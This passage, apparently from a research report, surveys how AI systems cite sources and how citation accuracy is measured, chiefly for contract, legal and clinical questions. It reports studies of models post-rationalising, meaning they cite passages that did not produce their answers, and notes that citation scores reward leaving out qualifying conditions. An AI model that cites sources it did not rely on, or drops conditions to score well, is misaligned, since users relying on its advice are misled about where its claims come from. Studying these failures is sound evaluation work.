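Developers can attach the source at different points. With Anthropic's interface, the model cites while it writes. The software first divides a plain-text document into sentences, and the model marks which sentence or run of sentences supports each claim. The software then converts that mark into the quoted text and its character positions. For the document "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", a citation for the colour of the sky starts at position 20, counting from zero, and stops just before position 36. A developer can look up those positions in the clause tree to get a clause number. Because the software copies the quote from the document, the model cannot misquote it, though it can still choose the wrong sentence. The interface cannot cite a scanned PDF with no extractable text.

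*Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReClaim, a method that reverses the order by having the model select a quotation before it writes the claim based on it. The model repeats these two steps until the answer is complete. To keep the quotations accurate, the software arranges the source sentences in a branching structure called a prefix tree. While quoting, the model can choose only a next token that continues one of those sentences, and it has to finish the sentence. This guarantees whole, exact sentences, but it would block a legitimate quotation that joins a list's opening words to its third item, unless the developer had prepared that combination beforehand.

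One version of ReClaim uses two models. The first receives all the passages and selects the quotations. The second writes the claims and receives only the quotations and claims so far, which makes it harder for it to add material from elsewhere in the contract. However, if the first model selects clause 4.1 and omits clause 4.2, the second has no access to the condition in clause 4.2.

A third approach finds the evidence after the answer is written. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to compare every sentence of an answer with every sentence of its sources and label each pair +1 for support, −1 for contradiction or 0 for irrelevance. A five-sentence answer and a 200-sentence contract would produce 1,000 labels. The method works on an answer from any model, and it can show the user text that contradicts a claim.

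Marking contradicting sentences seems to matter. In a study with 30 people, participants identified 27.9% of contradictions when they had links to whole documents, 23.4% when eTracer marked only supporting sentences, and 51.9% when it marked contradicting sentences too. The material came from fields such as medicine, finance and technology, and the researchers wrote most of the contradictions themselves because they found only 94 natural ones. Contracts also contain a relationship that the three labels don't capture well. Clause 4.2 is relevant to the claim that a customer can leave if her speed is below the minimum, but it neither supports the claim nor flatly contradicts it.

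Ironclad's system combines elements of these designs. It uses a model to extract facts such as renewal dates and signatories from contracts, but its developers found that searching the contract for the extracted value often failed. The model might return "January 1, 2025" where the contract has "1/1/2025", or "Net 30" where the contract has a sentence about payment within thirty days. A company's name might appear in three places, only one of which is the right source. The model therefore also writes a location hint that includes a few neighbouring words. In one example, "Chief Executive Officer" appears twice on a page, and the hint places the right one in the vendor's signature block, just below Jane Smith's signature. A second model uses the hint to select the exact words on the page, which the software highlights.

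If the second model finds nothing, Ironclad's software uses text matching instead so it can still highlight something. That may suit a company lawyer who reviews each result, but a tenant could easily think the highlight confirms the claim. An assistant for consumers would do better to show that it found no source.

None of these designs is clearly the best. Yeginbergen and colleagues compared versions of all three on the same sets of questions, using small models, and the design that located the supporting passage most accurately varied from set to set.

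### Did the model use the clause it cites?

Even a citation that passes every check so far may not show where the claim came from. A model might answer "one month's notice" because many leases require it, then cite a clause that fits. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It defines a citation as faithful only if the document was in the model's input, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Under this definition, citations added afterwards in a separate step, as in eTracer, are unfaithful by design, although they can be correct and useful.

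Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They copied a few words from one of its answers into another passage and asked the question again. A model that had used the original passage would be unlikely to cite the altered one. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, and in 57% when it was a relevant passage that the model had previously ignored.

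*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model and a stricter count. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Further training that rewarded correct answers didn't reduce the rate.

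van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They swapped parts of its internal activity between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document, and it could run separately from the process that produced the answer. By strengthening the components involved, they restored more than 90% of missing citations with hardly any effect on whether the answers were right.

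All these experiments used small or fairly old models and general-knowledge questions, many of which a model could answer from memory. A model is unlikely to have memorised a particular tenant's lease, but it has learned what leases usually contain, so it could still guess a standard term without reading the clause. If the guess matches the clause, the tenant loses nothing, and if it doesn't, a good support check should catch it. Omissions are more worrying. A model that relies on what leases usually contain may miss an unusual exception in the tenant's lease, and the support check covers only the claims in the answer.

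Developers can test whether a model relied on the clause it cites. Wallat and colleagues point out that if someone changes the relevant information in a cited source, a model that relied on it should give a different answer or turn to other evidence. For a lease, a developer could change the notice period from 30 days to 45, ask the same question again and see which number the model gives.

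## How is citation quality measured, and how do models score?

Researchers have been measuring AI citations for about five years, but they count different things. One test may count the claims that have a citation, another the claims that the cited text fully supports, and a third the answers that contain an unsupported claim. In one recent test, 98% of a model's claims had a citation, but the cited text fully supported 37% of them.

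### The "according to" test

Many later tests build on a definition from Google. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) calls a statement "attributable to identified sources" if a typical reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the cited passage and s is the statement. The statement first has to make sense on its own. In the paper's example, a user asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and it replies, "he was 25 years old". An annotator adds Harrison's name and the album to the reply, then compares it with a passage that gives his date of birth and the release date. The passage doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out, so the reply passes.

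Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the truth of the source to other tests, so a claim that matched an outdated lease could pass.

Human annotation is slow, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the comparison. Their test, ALCE, has 3,000 general-knowledge questions. The software treats each sentence of an answer as one statement and uses an entailment check to decide whether the cited passages imply it. Write φ(text, s) = 1 if the text implies sentence s, and 0 if it doesn't. For a sentence s with a set of citations C:

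- Citation recall is 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In other words, it doesn't support the sentence alone, and the other citations support the sentence without it.
- Citation precision is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

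The software then averages recall over the sentences and precision over the citations. An answer about the invented broadband contract might score like this:

| Sentence | Clauses cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can leave free of charge if your speed falls below the minimum in your order confirmation | 4.1, 1.3, 12 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| You must report the fault by email | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
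| The order confirmation overrides these terms if they conflict | 9.2 | 1 | 1 |

The answer's recall is 2/3, or 67%, and its precision is 3/5, or 60%. The second sentence fails because clause 4.2 requires the customer to report the fault but doesn't mention email. Clause 12, on liability, adds no support for the first sentence.

That first sentence gets full recall although it omits the 30-day repair condition in clause 4.2. If the model had cited clause 4.2 instead of clause 12, a checker that detected the condition would find that the three cited clauses together don't imply the sentence, and recall would fall to 0. A checker that missed the condition would treat clause 4.2 as irrelevant and give it 0 for precision, as it did clause 12. The model would score higher by citing only clauses 4.1 and 1.3, which would get full recall and precision. Adding the condition to the sentence and citing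 clause 4.2 for it would get the same scores. Training a contract assistant on these two scores alone would therefore do little to encourage it to show qualifying clauses.

The 2023 results are now mostly of historical interest. ChatGPT, given five Wikipedia passages per question, scored 73.6% for recall and 72.5% for precision on one set of factual questions. Recall was 26.7% when ChatGPT answered from memory and software found a passage for each sentence afterward. On open-ended questions from Reddit, about half of what ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote lacked full support.

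### Accurate quotes, incomplete support

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much closer to a clause-citation rule. Fourteen models from six companies answered 222 clinical questions using four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. An AI model wrote three questions for each of 74 guideline sections. One asks for a fact, one describes a patient, and one asks how to discuss the matter with a patient. All 14 models received the same retrieved sections, so differences in search can't explain differences in their scores. Their instructions were to write two or three short sentences and to follow each clinical claim with a short verbatim quote.

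The researchers put every sentence that made a clinical claim through three checks in turn:

1. Covered: a citation follows the sentence.
2. Verbatim: a program finds the quoted words in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses.
3. Fully supported: another model, acting as a judge, reads the question, the sentence and its quotes, and finds that the quotes establish every point in the sentence.

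These checks correspond to the first three levels of requirement. The table gives results for eight of the models as percentages of all sentences that made a claim. The last two columns come from follow-up experiments.

| Model | Covered | Verbatim | Fully supported | After a second search | Fully supported, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
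| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |

Eleven of the 14 models attached a verbatim quote to more than 90% of their claims. The other three were all small models. Some of them put all their citations at the end of the answer or left the last sentence without one.

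Some of the strongest models have the largest gaps between how often they quote verbatim and how often the quotes fully support their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached verbatim quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. The quotes were rarely irrelevant. Of the 645 sentences with a verbatim quote, the judge found 399 partially supported, 2 unsupported and none contradicted. Most of the shortfall came from details missing from the quotes. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote included the dose and the purpose, but not when to start.

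Long sentences explain part of the gap. More than half of Opus 5's quoted sentences had at least 35 words, and the judge found full support for 28% of those, compared with 59% of its sentences under 25 words. GPT-5.4 scored 72% on its long sentences and 81% on its short ones, so it was also better at choosing quotes.

Zhang and colleagues then had a model search the same guideline sections for the missing evidence. Adding the claims for which it found a passage raised Opus 5's score from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the unsupported details therefore seem to have come from the guidelines, and Opus 5 had not quoted enough. The 85.1% is probably slightly too high, because the software confirmed that each newly found passage was in the guideline, but nothing rechecked whether the passage supplied the missing support.

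Full support also rose when a revised prompt asked for a passage supporting every point in the claim, instead of the original "a SHORT verbatim passage". It reached 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.6% for GPT-5 mini, while quotes across all the models became about 27% longer. A rule that asks only for a short quote could therefore produce accurate quotes that often leave part of the claim unsupported.

The percentages are less certain than the decimals suggest. In two more runs with the original prompt, Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, and GPT-5 mini scored 81.8% and 79.5%.

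### What a clinical test says about contracts

Clinical guidelines and contracts both consist of sections in which small differences in wording matter. Answering questions about either requires the model to work from supplied text and quote it. The judge found that 40 of Opus 5's sentences made a recommendation stronger than it was in the quote, for example by changing "should" to "must", and that nine applied advice to a wider group of patients. A contract assistant could make the same mistakes by turning an option into a duty, or by extending a right from customers with a slow line to all customers.

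Contracts might be harder in one respect. Zhang and colleagues drew each question from a single section, so the main evidence was usually in one place, while the broadband customer's question requires a right, a definition, a condition and an order confirmation that she hasn't uploaded. However, clinical answers tend to combine doses, thresholds and patient groups in one sentence, and each detail needs support. Many contract questions have simpler answers. Only tests on contracts can show which effect is larger.

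The clinical test also stops at level 3. The judge is given only the question, the sentence and its quotes, so it can't detect an exception elsewhere in the guideline.

### From wrong claims to wrong answers

Researchers now often report two error rates. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that lack support, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers containing at least one such claim. The claim-level rate can understate the risk to a tenant who acts on an AI answer, because she relies on the whole answer.

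The best-known answer-level figures for commercial products come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), which tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Both companies had advertised their tools as avoiding hallucinations, but the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They often cited a real source that didn't support the answer, which is the error that a level 2 check misses. The products have had more than two years to change, so the figures are weak evidence of how current versions perform.

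In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli tested eight legal RAG systems that they had assembled themselves. They paired two search methods, one based on keywords and one on meaning, with four models: GPT-5, GPT-4, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 8B. None of these models is new. The 317 questions covered the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and Luxembourg civil law. The share of answers with an unsupported claim ranged from 8.3%, for GPT-5 with keyword search on civil law, to 48.3%, for Llama with meaning-based search on the GDPR.

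A low claim-level rate can produce a fairly high answer-level rate. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with keyword search had a claim-level rate of 1.5% and wrote about 18 claims per answer. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong, then:

- Chance that all 18 claims are supported: 0.985¹⁸ ≈ 0.76
- Chance of at least one unsupported claim: 1 − 0.76 = 0.24, or 24%

The observed rate was 20.1%, or 30 of 149 answers. It is lower than the calculated 24% partly because errors tend to occur together. The 30 answers contained 51 unsupported claims, and half of the answers had more than one. The calculation also shows that a useful standard would be demanding, since the claim-level error rate would have to fall below 0.3% for 95% of 18-claim answers to be free of errors.

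Shorter answers look safer on this measure. At the same 1.5% error rate per claim, an answer with five claims would have about a 7% chance of containing an error. That is a real advantage if the missing claims are padding, but an assistant could also improve its answer-level rate by leaving out conditions.

The definition of an error is also more lenient than a citation rule would be. The questions come from ClaimRAG-LAW, a test set introduced in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026). The paper counts a claim as hallucinated only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it, so a correct claim that the model seems to have drawn from memory doesn't count. For GPT-5 with meaning-based search on the GDPR, 5.6% of claims were hallucinated and another 8.6% were correct but had no support in the retrieved passages. If the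 assistant had to cite a source for every claim, both groups would fail, about 14% of its claims, because it would have no passage to cite.

GPT-4 wrote the ClaimRAG-LAW questions, and a legal expert checked them. To see whether the results would hold elsewhere, Das and colleagues ran six of the systems on 142 questions that another legal expert wrote by hand. They concluded that the main trends held, and Llama was again weak. But GPT-5 with keyword search went from the lowest error rate on the original civil law questions, 8.3%, to errors in 33.8% of its answers to the expert's civil law questions, which tied it for second worst of the six. GPT-4 with meaning-based search had errors in only 8.5% of its answers to the same expert's questions. A buyer who relied on the first set of results could have chosen one of the weaker systems on the second.

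Models had particular trouble with questions that assume something false. One question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't. On the expert's 26 GDPR questions of this kind, GPT-5 with keyword search made an unsupported claim in 8 answers, and Llama with the same search did so in 14. Tenants could easily ask similar questions, such as how much notice they need to use a break clause that their lease doesn't have.

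### Testing statutes and legal reasoning

Two other tests cover citations to legislation. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) introduced LegalHalBench, which checks answers to 1,988 questions on Chinese civil and criminal law for hallucinations, including in the statutes they rely on. The benchmark covers more than 800 provisions. Most of the civil questions came from people who had contacted a law firm by phone or online, so they are probably closer to what the public asks than questions written by a model. A language model drafted the reference answers to these questions, and legal experts corrected them and supplied the statutes.

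*CitaLaw* (2024) tests how well nine models, seven of them built for law, support legal answers with citations. Its scoring follows the legal syllogism, in which a rule and the facts of a case together lead to a conclusion. That structure suits contract advice, because a claim that this customer "can leave" needs evidence of both the rule and the facts. Clause 4.1 supplies the rule about leaving, but no quote from the contract can establish that her speed is below the minimum.

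*LexAgentHallu* (2026) points out that both tests examine single answers. In a longer conversation, an assistant can also forget or misremember what the user told it earlier, such as the date she reported the fault.

### How reliable are automatic judges?

Most of these scores depend on software that checks whether a passage supports a claim, and its results are sometimes wrong. Gao and colleagues found that their automatic check agreed with human labels about 85% of the time on citation recall and 78% on precision.

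Das and colleagues compared ClaimRAG-LAW's checker, which used an early version of GPT-4, with a legal expert's labels for 838 claims. The checker caught only 9 of the 31 claims that contradicted the source, and it wrongly flagged about 60 others as contradictions. It was better at identifying supported claims, but still poor for deciding which claims an assistant should release. On the GDPR, the expert disagreed with about 15% of the claims that the checker marked as supported, and the checker missed 27% of the claims that were supported. At those rates, an assistant would withhold more than a quarter of its supported claims and still release some unsupported ones. The same kind of checker produced the error rates for the eight legal systems, which makes those rates more uncertain.

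An automatic judge can also be too strict. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 532 questions about Canadian case law. A model wrote the questions from real court decisions, and law students and a paralegal prepared the reference answers. The automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled between 20% and 29% of the models' claims as unsupported by the documents the models had received.

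The researchers then examined two samples of 25 claims that the judge had flagged. The judge was wrong about roughly 42% of the sample from Gemma 4 and 60% of the sample from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of the wrongly flagged claims were introductory remarks or reasonable conclusions drawn from several documents. Some of the real errors would matter in a contract. One answer had "may not" where the source had "shall not", and another shortened "must do so if requested" to "must do so".

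After allowing for the false alarms, Zhao and colleagues estimated that between 8% and 29% of claims were hallucinated. The 8% combines Gemma's share of flagged claims with Gemini's share of correct flags, each the lowest of any model. Using each model's own figures gives about 12% for Gemma and 9% for Gemini. These numbers are rough because each depends on 25 claims. The samples also contained only flagged claims, so we can't tell from them how many unsupported claims the judge had passed.

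The judge in the clinical test did better. Two of the researchers labelled 70 of its cases without seeing its decisions. One agreed with it on 91% of them and the other on 89%. Both accepted all 30 claims that it had marked as fully supported. They also rated as fully supported 4 or 5 of the 30 that it had marked as partial, so it was slightly strict. If it made that mistake at the same rate on Opus 5's answers, Opus 5's true score in the first run would be around 46%, still far below the 98% for verbatim quotes. This judge was a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and its task was easier because it compared one sentence with a few short quotes instead of searching through long passages.

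The scores still depended on the judge. When Grok 4.3 judged the same quotes, the share of quoted claims with full support dropped from 79% to 66% for GPT-5 mini and from 38% to 30% for Opus 5. If a rule required, say, 75% full support, GPT-5 mini would pass with the original judge and fail with Grok 4.3, so the rule would have to specify a judge or rely on human labels.

Researchers have begun to build tests for the checkers themselves. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduces PARCEL, a set of deliberately difficult claims based on recent decisions of New York's highest court. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) uses briefs that lawyers filed in court, along with 300 answers from an older data set. The original labels for those answers recorded whether two of a model's outputs agreed, not whether either was correct, so the researchers checked all 300 by hand.

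## How well do models read contracts, and do source checks help?

Most tests of how well AI models read contracts rely on two public datasets, CUAD and ContractNLI. Both contain business agreements, not leases or consumer subscriptions, so the results apply only indirectly to advice for tenants or broadband customers.

CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, has 510 commercial contracts from EDGAR, the American database of company filings. Law students searched each contract for 41 types of clause, such as renewal terms, liability caps and governing law. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the students had 70 to 100 hours of training and worked under experienced lawyers. They marked 13,101 clauses, according to *MExAS* (2026), a search benchmark that reuses these clauses. Each test question pairs a contract with a clause type and asks for the relevant words,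 if there are any. About 70% of the questions have no answer, because most contracts lack most of the 41 types.

ContractNLI tests models on non-disclosure agreements, in which someone promises to keep information secret. For each agreement, the model decides whether the contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of the same 17 statements, such as that the recipient may share the information with its employees. Where the contract supports or contradicts a statement, annotators also marked the passages that show this. A test can therefore score the conclusion and the evidence separately, which makes ContractNLI closer than CUAD to what a citation rule would require.

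Both datasets have weaknesses as tests. Because ContractNLI repeats its 17 statements, a program can do fairly well without reading any contract. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, built one that predicts the label only from which statement it receives, and it was right 65.9% of the time. CUAD's weakness is its rare clauses. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, found that only 9 of the 41 types are present in at least 30 of the 102 test contracts and absent from at least 30. One type, price restrictions, never occurs in the test contracts. Both datasets have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen the answers in training.

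### Can models find the clause?

Liu and colleagues gave 19 models from around mid-2025 the full text of each CUAD test contract. For each question, the models had to return the sentences that answered it or reply "no related clause". An answer counted as correct only if it included everything the annotators had highlighted. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a clause, returns only part of it, or returns text for a clause that the contract lacks.

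| Model | F1 | Existing clauses it said were absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.644 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning on | 0.540 | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.497 | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.392 | 21.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.188 | 0.0% |

Gemma 3 4B had the lowest F1 in the table, though it never overlooked a clause completely, presumably because it nearly always returned something. Tekin measured the same tendency in an older extraction model, which he had set to find at least 90% of the clauses of each type where possible. It returned text for 1,335 of the 2,938 questions that had no answer, or 45.4%. An assistant that did this with a lease would often report a break clause that isn't there.

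Scores varied widely by clause type. GPT-4.1 mini scored about 0.9 for governing law and the names of the parties, but close to zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice period for stopping a renewal. A subscriber would need to know that notice period to cancel in time. But some of the near-zero scores may be based on only a few contracts, and the models are now more than a year old.

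### Does a right answer come with the right evidence?

Nayakanti and colleagues asked models for a conclusion and verbatim quotations on ContractNLI, then scored the two separately. Among the models they hadn't trained themselves, GPT-5.2 gave the most correct conclusions, 80.8%, so a buyer choosing on accuracy alone would have picked it. But on the 1,188 questions with marked evidence, it supplied quotations that all matched the contract only 48.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.1% on conclusions and 70.9% on quotations, and Gemma 4 31B scored 78.6% and 77.5%.

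These rates are much lower than those in the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, where most models attached a verbatim quote to more than 90% of their claims. That test called for short quotes and allowed differences in formatting, which probably explains some of the gap.

The models also tended to quote too few passages. The annotators had marked about two passages per question, while Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, quoted just over one. The annotators had marked about 83% of the passages it quoted, but it found only 35% of all the passages they marked. ContractNLI doesn't record whether an omitted passage contained an exception or merely repeated the point, so the harm from these omissions is unclear.

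A model that quotes one passage may not have understood how it combines with others. *COMPACT* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,700 invented situations based on 633 real contracts. Each model got a situation and the relevant clauses, so it didn't have to find them, and had to decide whether the company had complied, had broken the contract, or was in a situation the clauses didn't cover. Five small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) scored from 34% to 57%, while guessing would be right about a third of the time. After training on similar examples, they reached 74% to 79%, so even small models can learn much of this skill. A legal expert who checked 50 of the situations agreed with the answer key on 46.

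### Can models spot a planted flaw?

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used a model to plant flaws in contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. The flaws were of five kinds: ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, broken structure and direct inconsistency. Each kind could make the contract conflict with itself or with the law, which gives ten categories. A consumer's contract could contain similar flaws by accident, such as a 30-day notice period in one clause and 60 days in another.

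In the simplest task, the models received the original and the altered contract and judged whether there was a discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the flawed contracts from CUAD, but it flagged so many contracts that only about half of those it flagged had a flaw. Its overall accuracy was 47% to 50%. The reported scores imply that about half the files had a flaw, so random guessing would have done as well. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was lower, at 32% to 36%.

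The models then had to locate each flaw, explain it and, where it broke the law, cite the law. The best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. Two AI judges usually gave the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity, but between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness. The models had no legal texts to search, so the low citation score mainly shows the danger of citing law from memory. All four models were fairly old when the test came out. The flaws were also artificial. Three language-technology researchers reviewed a quarter of them, but the only legal expert involved had checked the categories, not the individual flaws.

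### Which details go wrong?

Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, studied the errors models make after they have found a clause. They ran four models over all 510 CUAD contracts three times, asking for all 41 clause types, and obtained 249,252 results. An automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each extracted clause with the annotators' version.

The models were reasonably good at telling whether a clause existed. They reported 8% to 19% of absent clauses as present and missed 5% to 18% of the clauses that were there. They were much worse at getting a clause's content right. The judge found an error in the model's account of 51% to 57% of the clauses it had correctly detected, and the rate depended heavily on clause type.

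| Model | All types | Numeric | Obligation | Factual | Temporal | Direction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 36.0% | 29.5% | −0.024 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 70.3% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 29.7% | +0.161 |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.1% | 66.8% | 69.1% | 39.3% | 29.0% | −0.202 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 46.9% | 35.1% | −0.190 |

Numeric clauses include liability caps and minimum purchases. Obligation clauses cover duties and rights, such as exclusivity or termination rights. Temporal clauses cover dates, renewal terms and notice periods. A date is usually a single value that a model can copy, while an obligation may depend on who must act, when, and with what exceptions. Yadav and Gurugubelli suspect that numeric errors come from models filling in typical figures, such as a $5 million liability cap, but they didn't test this directly.

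Between 62% and 71% of the errors were errors of scope, where the extracted text covered a different range of people, products or situations from the annotated clause. Many of the rest involved a condition that the model had added or left out. To compare these two, Yadav and Gurugubelli calculate a Risk Direction Index:

(percentage of errors with an added condition − percentage with an omitted condition) ÷ 100

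Of GPT-5.2's errors, 21.0% added a condition. Its index of +0.161 means that about 4.9% omitted one, since (21.0 − 4.9) ÷ 100 = 0.161. Qwen3 32B more often omitted conditions (23.7% of errors) than added them (about 3.5%), for an index of −0.202. The two models have almost the same overall error rate, but their mistakes would affect a tenant differently. A tenant using Qwen might read that she can end her lease, but not that she must first have lived there for a year. With GPT-5.2, she might read about a condition that her lease doesn't contain, which she could discover by looking for it in the cited clause. The index covers only about a quarter of each model's errors, though, because it excludes scope errors.

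The error rates need caution because they all come from one automatic judge, and nobody compared its decisions with a lawyer's. The judge was told to mark a whole clause wrong if the model's answer differed from the annotators' in a number, a time limit, an exception or "must" versus "may". It saw only the two answers, not the contract. The models were told to include exceptions and cross-references, so if one quoted a genuine exception that the annotators hadn't highlighted, the judge was supposed to mark the clause wrong and could record the exception as an added condition. Some of GPT-5.2's "inventions" may therefore be real contract text, possibly the sort of qualifying clause that level 4 would require.

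The 51% to 57% figures therefore don't measure how likely a model is to give someone wrong advice about a contract. The gap between temporal and obligation clauses is more informative, but the strict rules may explain part of it too, because a long obligation gives the judge more details to object to.

### Do source checks help with tenancy questions?

The closest test of a citation requirement is *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 2,000 questions about renting a home in New South Wales, Australia, and kept 300 for the final test. They used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in five configurations, each with one more safeguard than the last. Even the first configuration had retrieved sources to work from, so the study measures the value of checking sources the model already has.

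Two legal experts graded the responses. Evidence support is the share of important claims that the cited source fully supports (level 3). A response had a serious failure if it contained any of seven faults, including a material misstatement of the law, a made-up citation, an unsupported deadline or sum, or a dangerous omission. Failing to ask for a decisive missing fact also counted. The last column shows how often the system correctly chose whether to answer, ask a question, abstain or refer the tenant to someone else.

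| Configuration | Safeguard added | Accuracy | Evidence support | Serious failures | Right kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | None | 82.3% | 70.2% | 20.7% | 68.3% |
| Applicability-aware retrieval | Check that sources fit the jurisdiction, tenancy and topic | 83.0% | 77.8% | 15.7% | 68.7% |
| Evidence-first generation | Select the evidence, then build a cautious answer from it | 83.7% | 84.5% | 11.7% | 69.0% |
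| Evidence-checked generation | Compare important statements with the cited evidence | 83.7% | 91.2% | 8.0% | 69.0% |
| Full system | Decide whether to answer, ask, abstain or refer | 84.0% | 92.0% | 5.7% | 88.7% |

Serious failures fell from 62 to 17 out of 300 responses as Liang and colleagues added four safeguards. Filtering out inapplicable law removed 15 failures, starting from the evidence removed 12, checking claims against that evidence removed 11, and deciding whether to answer at all removed 7. About half the improvement came from the two evidence steps, which most resemble a citation rule. However, the safeguards were always added in the same order, and a different order might have changed how much each one appeared to contribute. The overall drop is much larger than chance would explain, but with only 300 questions, the effect of each step is less certain.

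The first system reached the right outcome on 247 questions and the last on 252, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The source checks mostly improved the claims around the main answer. Without them, a system might correctly tell a tenant that her landlord can raise the rent but add a notice period that no source supports. An unsupported deadline also counts as a serious failure even if it is right, which favours systems that check their sources. Some of the 45 failures that disappeared may therefore have been true statements without a proper source.

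The study tested one small, older model on the law of one Australian state. A stronger model would probably make fewer serious errors, leaving fewer for the checks to remove. A more important limit for a clause-citation rule is that the sources were tenancy-law material, not individual leases. The results show that checking claims against legal sources can help, but not whether a system would notice that clause 14 of a particular lease limits clause 6.

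### Why checks remove more errors than they correct

Yadav and Gurugubelli also built a checking system and tested it on 120 CUAD contracts. One AI agent challenges an extracted clause with questions suited to the clause's type, such as whether a figure appears in the contract. A second agent defends the clause using only verbatim quotations. A verifier then searches the contract independently, and another agent makes the final decision. All of them use the same model, Gemma 4 26B.

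The system cut invented clauses by 45%, from 524 to 287, but errors about the content of real clauses only fell from 642 to 641. An invented clause is fairly easy to expose because the defending agent has nothing to quote. The agent can always quote a real clause, even if the model has misunderstood it, and an agent using the same model may well misunderstand it in the same way. For contract advice, the lack of improvement in content errors matters more than the drop in invented clauses, because content errors were already more common.

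*RagHarnessDebugger* reports a similar difficulty on ContractNLI. One model gives a first answer. The same model and a second one then each read the evidence without seeing that answer, and the system may revise the answer. Its final version raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.4% on one group of contracts and from 79.8% to 80.8% on another. The gains are small partly because of a veto, which restores the first answer if one of these later readings counts against the proposed replacement. On the first group of contracts, the veto prevented 40 of 46 changes that would have made a right answer wrong, but it also blocked 25 of 40 changes that would have corrected a wrong one. For most of the initial errors, none of the models had produced a usable correct answer, so no rule for choosing among their answers could have helped.

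Source checks can be useful even if they rarely correct wrong answers, because a contract assistant can also withhold a claim that fails a check.

### What do the checks cost?

Reading a contract with a model is cheap. Liu and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-4.1 on the CUAD test at about $50, or roughly 1.2 cents for each of 4,128 questions, even though every question came with a whole contract.

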